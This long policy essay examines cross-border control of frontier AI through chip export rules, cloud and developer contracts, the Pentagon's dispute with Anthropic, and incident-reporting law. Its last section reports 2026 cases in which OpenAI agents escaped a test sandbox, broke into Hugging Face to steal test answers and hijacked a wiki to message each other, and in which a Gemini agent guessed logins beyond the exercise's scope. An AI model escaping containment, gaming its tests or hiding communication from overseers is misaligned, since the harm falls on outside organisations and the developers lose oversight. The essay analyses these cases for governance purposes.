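Nvidia can decline to sell more chips, refuse to repair those it has already sold, and stop supplying software updates. Without these, a data centre would probably keep running for months or years, but its capacity would fall as chips failed and its software would become less secure. Some of Nvidia's software needs a valid licence to work at full speed, including a product for dividing a chip among several virtual machines, but a customer can do without that product by giving each virtual machine whole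 chips.

In December 2025 Nvidia also announced monitoring software that can help locate chips. It was optional, customers had to install it themselves, and Nvidia said it could read data but not send commands. Nvidia now plans location checks for certain overseas cloud providers, but even these could show it only that a chip had gone missing.

BIS has one legal power over installed chips that the manufacturer lacks. US export rules forbid people to use or service an item that they know was exported or transferred in breach of those rules. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break this rule, because the chips were probably designed or made with American technology without permission. The same rule could make it illegal to keep running a model on smuggled Nvidia chips. BIS couldn't use it to stop a dangerous model running on chips that AWS bought lawfully.

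### China's accusation

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over security risks in its H20 chip, just after the US government had decided to allow sales of the chip again. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to have tracking functions, and said that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It told Nvidia to explain the alleged "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting documents.

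Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later it published its broader statement against kill switches. In it, David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that a secret control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government plan to give the authorities a way into encrypted phone calls. The government abandoned that plan after researchers found flaws in it.

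The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. One could still exist, since outsiders can't easily inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors, but Nvidia would be risking its entire foreign business by hiding it. The regulator had other reasons to make the accusation, such as encouraging Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

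The episode shows that a proposal in Congress can damage trust in a product before anyone has built the proposed feature. It also shows that a customer's government has some power over a chip supplier, because China could make the H20 hard to sell even though it couldn't make Nvidia redesign it.

### Location checks and built-in controls

The Chip Security Act, the proposal that worried the Chinese regulator, is still before Congress. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips.

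A location signal can work without GPS. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets a limit on the distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most

$$\frac{300{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times 0.01\ \text{s}}{2} = 1{,}500\ \text{km}$$

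away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key or breaking the chip's security. A slow answer proves little, because an honest customer may simply have a bad connection.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. MIT Technology Review reported Foster's account in November, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster benefits if the bill looks practical, but Nvidia's monitoring software makes his claim easy to believe.

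Some critics also say the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but should require unannounced ones, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but the point seems right. The Commerce Department could choose inspections instead of location signals. It would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after that.

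Supporters want to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Rehman expected the final text in December.

Some researchers would go much further than location checks. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building controls into chips, including a licence that would need regular renewal. If the chip's owner broke the terms, the regulator or the manufacturer could refuse to renew it, and the chip would stop working or slow down. This would let the supplier's government disable chips that are already in somebody else's data centre, which it cannot do today.

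It would also create a target for hackers and a reason to buy from someone else. Reber's objection fully applies here, because anyone who stole the renewal keys might be able to disable data centres around the world. Supporters can reply that manufacturers already protect the keys for software updates. But even a perfectly secure off switch in a chip would be a crude safety tool. Chips perform arithmetic, and there is no simple way to detect at the chip level whether that arithmetic is for a bank's chatbot or a hospital's scheduling system. Switching off a group of chips could therefore stop both, and the host could restart the chatbot on other chips.

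### Could a chip licence include safety duties?

No chip condition published so far requires anyone to report harm that a model has caused, install a safer version, or shut down a model because it is dangerous.

| Rule or agreement | What companies must report | Conditions about models |
|---|---|---|
| H200 licences for China | Sales figures, test results and remote customers | Limits on who may receive newly trained weights |
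| November 2026 rule | Exports to American-owned companies in the five countries | None about safety |
| Microsoft and G42 | Unpublished | A promise of responsible use, with few public details |
| Chip Security Act, as introduced | Suspected diversion or tampering | None |

The US government could probably add such conditions. If it can forbid a Chinese buyer from sharing a model's weights, it could also tell a data centre in Abu Dhabi to report serious incidents, or to stop running a model when BIS asks. The data centre would have a strong reason to comply as long as it wanted more chips.

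Such a condition would not cover the bank's chatbot, because AWS needs no licence for its chips in Ireland and BIS would have no licence to attach the condition to. It would also bind the data centre's operator, which can switch a model off but may not be able to correct it. And BIS would need staff who understand AI incidents as well as smuggling.

Stanford FSI considers a related bargain, in which the United States would guarantee other countries access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. A large obstacle is that many governments don't trust American guarantees. The bargain looks most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, and Stanford FSI gives Brazil's energy as one example. Brazilian companies now need American licences for advanced chips, so the two governments have a reason to negotiate, but the United States could easily use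 its leverage to keep the chips away from China instead of securing safety commitments.

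## How much can the deploying organisation settle by contract?

The French bank can't issue warrants or refuse export licences, so it has to get what it needs from AWS and the model's developer by contract. It answers to its own supervisor for the chatbot, but it can't retrain the underlying model, and a US company will design the next version.

### What the bank owes its supervisor

Most of the AI Act's duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems, so they would bind the bank only if its chatbot did something like deciding who gets a loan.

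Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. It must also monitor how the system works, which a bank can do by following the governance rules it already follows under financial law. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and warn the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Fines for deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

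The bank is well placed to carry out the duty to suspend, because it can take its own chatbot offline without help. Monitoring is harder. The bank might notice that the chatbot rejects unusually many applicants from one district, but it may not be able to tell whether the cause is the model, AWS's filters or the bank's own instructions.

The provider that must be warned is the provider of the lending system, which is the bank itself if the bank built that system. Article 26 doesn't require anyone to pass the warning on to the company that trained the model, so the bank needs a contract with someone who will.

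None of this binds the bank yet. Article 26 has the same postponed dates as the rules for importers, so for credit scoring it applies from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already applies, and it regulates the bank's contracts as well as its largest suppliers. A bank remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it buys technology. Its contract must name the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. The supplier must also help when an incident affects the service and cooperate with the bank's supervisor.

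DORA requires more if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The bank then needs a right to inspect and audit the supplier, and warning of any development that could seriously affect the service. It also needs an exit plan, with a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A model that approves payments probably supports such a function, but a chatbot that explains failed payments may not.

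These rules give even a small bank some leverage. AWS can't properly serve EU banks without such clauses, so it offers a standard addendum containing them, and the bank doesn't have to negotiate each one.

The clauses work less well for the model itself. An auditor can check who has access to AWS's servers in Ireland, but that doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model or what it plans to change. DORA also has rules for subcontractors, but it is unclear whether they cover a developer that has given AWS a copy of its model and has no access to the running service.

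Switching to another model is also harder than moving files to another host. A different model can give different answers to the same instructions, so the bank would have to test its chatbot again before switching. If the replacement is another American model on AWS, the bank will still be exposed to American sanctions.

### What the standard terms allow

A customer that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock accepts both AWS's terms and Anthropic's, including Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported countries. The customer has to make sure its own users comply.

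The usage policy can be stricter than the law. Under the version that took effect in September 2025, a business that uses Claude for consumer-facing advice or decisions in fields that include loan approvals and creditworthiness must have a qualified professional review the result first, and must disclose the use of AI. A French bank could therefore owe Anthropic human review of its lending decisions more than two years before Article 26 requires human oversight of the same system. But a borrower can't easily enforce a promise the bank made to Anthropic, and Anthropic can't see the conversations on Bedrock.

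Companies revise their terms often, and a large bank will negotiate some of them. The standard versions still show where the negotiation starts.

| Event | Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 | AWS's standard customer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | If Anthropic believes the customer is breaking its rules or the service is at risk | Immediately on notice, for example if the use is a security risk or could make AWS liable |
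| Ending the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Ending it for legal reasons | Immediately, if Anthropic believes the law forbids the service | Immediately, to comply with the law or with government requests |
| Retiring a model | At least 60 days' notice | About six months' notice on Bedrock |

The third row matters most across borders. AWS's wording covers government "requests" as well as legal orders, and AWS can also end the agreement immediately if it loses its relationship with a partner whose technology it uses. A bank can negotiate the wording, and DORA's transition period should override the 30-day clause for a critical function. But if US law forbids AWS from serving the bank, the chatbot stops, and a promise of six more months' service gives the bank a claim for damages at best.

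The choice of law has a similar limit. AWS's French customers normally contract with its Luxembourg company under Luxembourg law. That determines how a court reads the contract, but it doesn't exempt the bank from the AI Act or AWS's American parent from US sanctions law.

### A rule about owners

Developers have long refused to serve certain countries. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies controlled from those countries, "regardless of where they operate". Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions such as China.

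If a Chinese company bought 60% of the French bank, the bank would lose access to Claude even though its headquarters, its customers, its data and the servers had not moved. Indirect ownership is trickier. Suppose the Chinese company owned 60% of a Luxembourg holding company, which in turn owned 60% of the bank. Multiplying the stakes gives

$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

or 36%, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company would control the holding company, which would control the bank, and the rule is about control. The bank would be unwise to rely on the multiplication.

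Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains the restrictions by saying that the laws of countries such as China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. European governments have the same worry about American cloud companies and the CLOUD Act.

The US government's November 2026 chip rule also depends on where a customer's parent company is, but Anthropic had adopted its ownership test more than a year earlier. A company can appeal a licence decision within the US government, whereas a customer that Anthropic excludes has only the rights its contract gives it. Anthropic's test also depends on finding out who owns its customers, which is difficult when they buy through a reseller.

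### When the customer is the Pentagon

Few customers have more bargaining power than the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the negotiation from both sides' emails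 and testimony.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. The department's main objection was about who decides how the model is used. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception, which would be a serious problem during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly objects to the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

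On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The department then gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

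Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have required AWS to stop selling Claude to everyone, including customers in Ireland and France, because AWS is a US military contractor. A dispute over one American customer's contract could therefore have shut down the French bank's chatbot, and nothing in the bank's own contract would have prevented it.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off inside a military network?

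The department first defended the designation by arguing that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. In a 17 March declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the company only supplies the model. Once a copy is running in the department's systems, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" it and can't see the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't intervene. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the usage policy, which was only a contractual limit. Ramasamy works for a party to the case, but the government offered no evidence to rebut his account.

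A week after the first declaration, Michael filed another that no longer mentioned a shut-off, only the risk from updates. The government later told the court that real-time access wasn't its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might supply a secretly sabotaged new version. Lin wasn't persuaded, because the department and its cloud providers test each version before using it and many other technology suppliers could also hide something in an update.

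The new argument fared better in the federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the issue of a "kill switch in real time" because the model would still be unpredictable, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. His majority opinion in September accepted that a model's developer shapes its behaviour through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

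The two courts' findings on the technology are compatible. A developer may have no control over a copy a customer already holds, but still have a lot of influence over the customer because it makes the next version. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals work without any connection to the developer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

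The findings don't apply to every customer. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene in real time, and a bank that buys directly from Anthropic sends each request to a service that Anthropic runs.

### Why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that this definition was aimed at covert acts and didn't cover openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin struck down the designation under that law and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US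 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition, which includes the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI.

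Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar argument about other contractors. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but the concern follows from the majority's reasoning. If enforcing an honest usage rule counts as manipulation, any supplier with such a rule is at risk of designation.

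The department may currently exclude Claude from its systems, but the wider bans are blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

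The department was a paying customer but didn't get the clause it wanted. Its ordinary remedy was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Any further step depended on powers that only a government has, so a French bank that objected to a usage rule could only negotiate or stop buying. France's defence ministry would be in much the same position with an American developer, because it can't designate a company under American law.

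The case also shows that a developer's safety rules depend partly on what its largest customers will tolerate. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and says the dispute cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A developer with less money or fewer other customers might have given in.

### Running the model yourself

A bank that dislikes other companies' terms can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. It can read all the logs and keep the same version for as long as it likes, even after the developer retires it. No developer can suspend the bank's access. A Chinese-owned company that Anthropic won't serve can do the same.

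Some licences still impose usage rules. Meta's Llama licence lists forbidden uses, for example, while the Apache licence that Alibaba uses for many Qwen models does not. To enforce such a list, the developer would have to learn of a breach from someone else and then sue.

The bank also takes over work that AWS or the developer used to do. Suppose researchers publish a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions and reveal account details. A Bedrock customer can ask AWS to adjust its filters, then wait for the developer to release a better version. A bank that runs its own model has to write and test a filter itself, or take the chatbot offline until it has one. It also has to protect the servers and watch for misuse, and it can't draw on what the developer has learned from other customers.

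The bank normally keeps the same roles under the AI Act, so its legal position changes less than its technical one. But the Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from writing documentation for the companies that build on them, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on an exempt model may therefore have to meet the duties of a provider of a high-risk system with whatever documentation the developer chose to publish.

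DORA still applies. The bank may have no supplier contract for a model it downloads for free, but it has to manage the risks of its own technology. If it rents servers, it also needs the usual audit rights and exit plan from the host.

Self-hosting doesn't solve the problem that Katsas described either. The Defense Department had copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't access or change, but it still depended on Anthropic for the next version. The bank would similarly depend on Alibaba or Meta, which could stop publishing weights at any time. The bank could retrain the old model itself, but few banks have the staff to do that well.

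An open-weight model may be more useful to the bank as a reserve. The bank could use Claude on Bedrock every day and keep a tested open-weight model ready as part of its DORA exit plan. Customers would probably get worse answers after a switch, but the chatbot could keep running if a developer changed its terms or AWS cut the bank off. The reserve would have to run on servers that AWS doesn't control, and the bank would have to keep testing it even in years when nothing goes wrong.

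## Who must report an incident that crosses borders?

Most laws on AI incidents require the model's developer to report them to the government that made the law. The government of the country where the harm happened may not be told. In 2026 companies and regulators had to apply these laws to prominent cases, after AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went outside their tests and got into other organisations' systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites.

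### Deadlines and thresholds

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible fixes. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report to the authority in the member state where the incident happened. If the French bank built a credit-scoring system on Claude and the system caused a serious incident, the bank might have to send a French authority a report about the system, and Anthropic might have to send the AI Office one about the model.

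A "serious incident", in the Article 3(49) definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

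DLA Piper, an international law firm, adds that companies have widely criticised the vagueness of these terms. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 that covers Article 73 but not Article 55, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). So developers of the most capable models, whose duty began in August 2025, have less help with the definition than companies covered by Article 73, whose duty has barely started. The Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the article will in practice have little to apply to before December 2027.

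Article 73 also narrows the duty for companies that must report equivalent incidents under other EU laws. The bank would probably have to report only infringements of fundamental rights under it, such as discrimination by a credit-scoring system.

For general-purpose models, a voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days in place of the EU AI Act's "without undue delay". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines, which run from two days for disrupted critical infrastructure to 15 for the least urgent cases. A developer with incomplete information reports what it knows and records what is missing. The Code sets a five-day deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", although the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity.

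American states use a different term, "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). From the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will set a 72-hour deadline.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three states define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show "materially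 increased catastrophic risk".

Cloud hosts must report cyber incidents, but not AI incidents as such. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, a host must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Under detailed EU rules, an incident is significant if, for example, it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than half an hour. The host reports to the member state where it has its main EU establishment, which may not be where its servers are. As 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) points out, the AI Act's reporting duties come on top of those in NIS2, DORA and the GDPR, so one event can require several reports.

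| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | Serious incident |
| Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
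| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority where the incident happened | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in 24-hour cases | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Critical safety incident |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California's |
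| NIS2 | Cloud hosts, among others | National cybersecurity authority | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month | Significant incident affecting the service |
| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and at most 24 after noticing it | Major technology incident |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data | Privacy authority | 72 hours | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely |

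The cyber rules require faster reporting, but they mostly concern attacks *on* a company, not attacks by software the company hosts. Suppose an agent running on Amazon Bedrock broke into a hospital's network while AWS's service worked normally. AWS would probably have nothing to report under NIS2. The hospital would probably have to report the break-in, but it might not know that an AI had done it.

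### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. The organisations that their agents affected were more spread out.

| Developer and incident | Victim | Who learned of it, and when | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, a US company with European customers | The public on 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July. OpenAI also told the AI Office | Article 55, though lawyers disagree |
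| OpenAI, spring | A dormant German-language wiki | Accounts conflict about a report to the Commission | Article 55, doubtful |
| OpenAI, May | RubyGems, an online software registry | The public in September, from independent researchers. No formal EU report | Article 55, depending on disputed facts |
| OpenAI, disclosed by September | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | The Australian government, a month after OpenAI found out | None of the rules above requires a report to Australia |
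| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Three outside organisations | The public by 31 July. Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily | Article 55, though lawyers disagree |
| Google, summer | Three companies | The public on 18 September, after a newspaper asked | Article 55, if the threshold was met |

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the autonomous attack, but the public didn't learn whose agents had carried it out until five days later, when OpenAI said that its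 own models were responsible.

In a smaller incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to leave messages for each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. On 18 September, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. OpenAI may have sent something that Euractiv didn't count as a formal report, but the public accounts don't establish whether it did.

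The Commission was clearer about RubyGems. Its spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Independent security researchers had revealed the incident on 11 September, writing that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and, among other things, tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing serious to report.

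Australia had the strongest reason to complain. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare portal breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

None of the laws in the first table requires a developer to warn the government of a country its agent has entered. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't require the harm to happen in the EU. In principle, OpenAI could therefore have to tell the EU about a break-in in Australia, though none of these laws would require it to tell the Australian government.

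Google's case involved one more company, the outside laboratory running the test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gemini found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

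The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, and the Act contains two exemptions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption fits poorly here because OpenAI and Anthropic develop models to sell them.

Article 2(8) is a better defence. It exempts research, testing and development of a model before it is on the market or in service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

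Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, says that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official answers that the Commission would not enforce the Act during a test, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official thought this had happened because Hugging Face serves European customers. Both views appear in a Taiwanese news report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

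Read literally, the words "real-world conditions" help the Commission less than they might seem to. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather reliable data and check that a system complies with the rules, and OpenAI wasn't trying to gather data at Hugging Face. But it is also odd to call the break-in "testing". The exemption covers an activity, which arguably ended when the agents left the sandbox.

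The Commission also made a broader argument to Soares, that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Some of the Act's duties do begin before release. For example, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the systemic-risk threshold. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions.

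The answer may depend partly on which of OpenAI's two models did what. Arnold and Llerena describe one as unreleased, but don't say the same of the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, Article 2(8) would protect OpenAI much less, although the company could reply that it was testing a version without the safeguards in customers' versions.

The Commission might also focus on how the companies assessed risk instead of on the break-ins themselves. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks like the Commission's best approach when a company already sells a closely related model in Europe. It is weaker when a developer has nothing on the EU market, even if its agents are just as dangerous.

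The Commission's view makes more sense as policy. A model can do the same damage the day before its release as the day after, and developers often test models with safeguards off. But the wording of Article 2(8) gives OpenAI and Anthropic a serious argument.

### Were the incidents serious enough?

If the Act applies, the incident still has to be "serious" to be reportable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the more doubtful view that the definition arguably wouldn't cover the attack, because nobody died or was hurt and it caused no infrastructure failure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious damage to property.

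There are at least two arguments that the break-in qualified as a serious incident. First, OpenAI's agents gained access to limited private data, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). If this included Europeans' personal data, the break-in might have led to an infringement of the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting breaches supports the same reading, but a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition.

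The wiki is a much weaker case. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts the account in which OpenAI did file a report, but finds it hard to fit chatter on a dormant website into any part of the definition. To explain why OpenAI would report an incident when it may not have had to, Hennis, who runs a compliance training business, points to the Code's statement that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A narrow reading of the law would also have looked bad just after OpenAI had promised to disclose more.

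The Code takes some account of incidents below the threshold. Hennis notes that it mentions near misses in three places, while the Act never mentions them. For example, a developer must reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. A signatory may therefore have to consider a near miss internally without reporting it separately to the AI Office.

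In California, officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July by going through the deception category one condition at a time:

- **Deceiving the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide anything.
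- **Outside a test designed to bring out the behaviour.** This is arguably true, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet, since the damage was limited and far from the mass casualties that the laws have in mind.

All of the conditions must hold at once. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know whether a model was being deceptive until someone has investigated, and a report is meant to start that investigation. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than a date and a short summary.

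Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met the states' reporting threshold. The shorter, 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois will therefore make little difference to incidents like these, because it applies only to reportable incidents.

Arnold and Llerena and the GovAI brief both call for governments to collect information before a disaster happens. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. One drawback is that a regulator could receive hundreds of reports about agents that tried a forbidden command and failed. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine minor incidents into periodic reports. In urgent cases, a developer could send a simple notice first and the details after dealing with the problem.

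### Reports that nobody clearly has to make

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has escaped, but in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must immediately report any incident with their models and promptly repair the damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued with Anthropic over its usage rules, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices for companies.

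The "must" in the task force's statement doesn't create a legal duty like the one in SB 53. A developer that hopes for federal contracts has good reason to comply, but no published threshold defines which incidents count.

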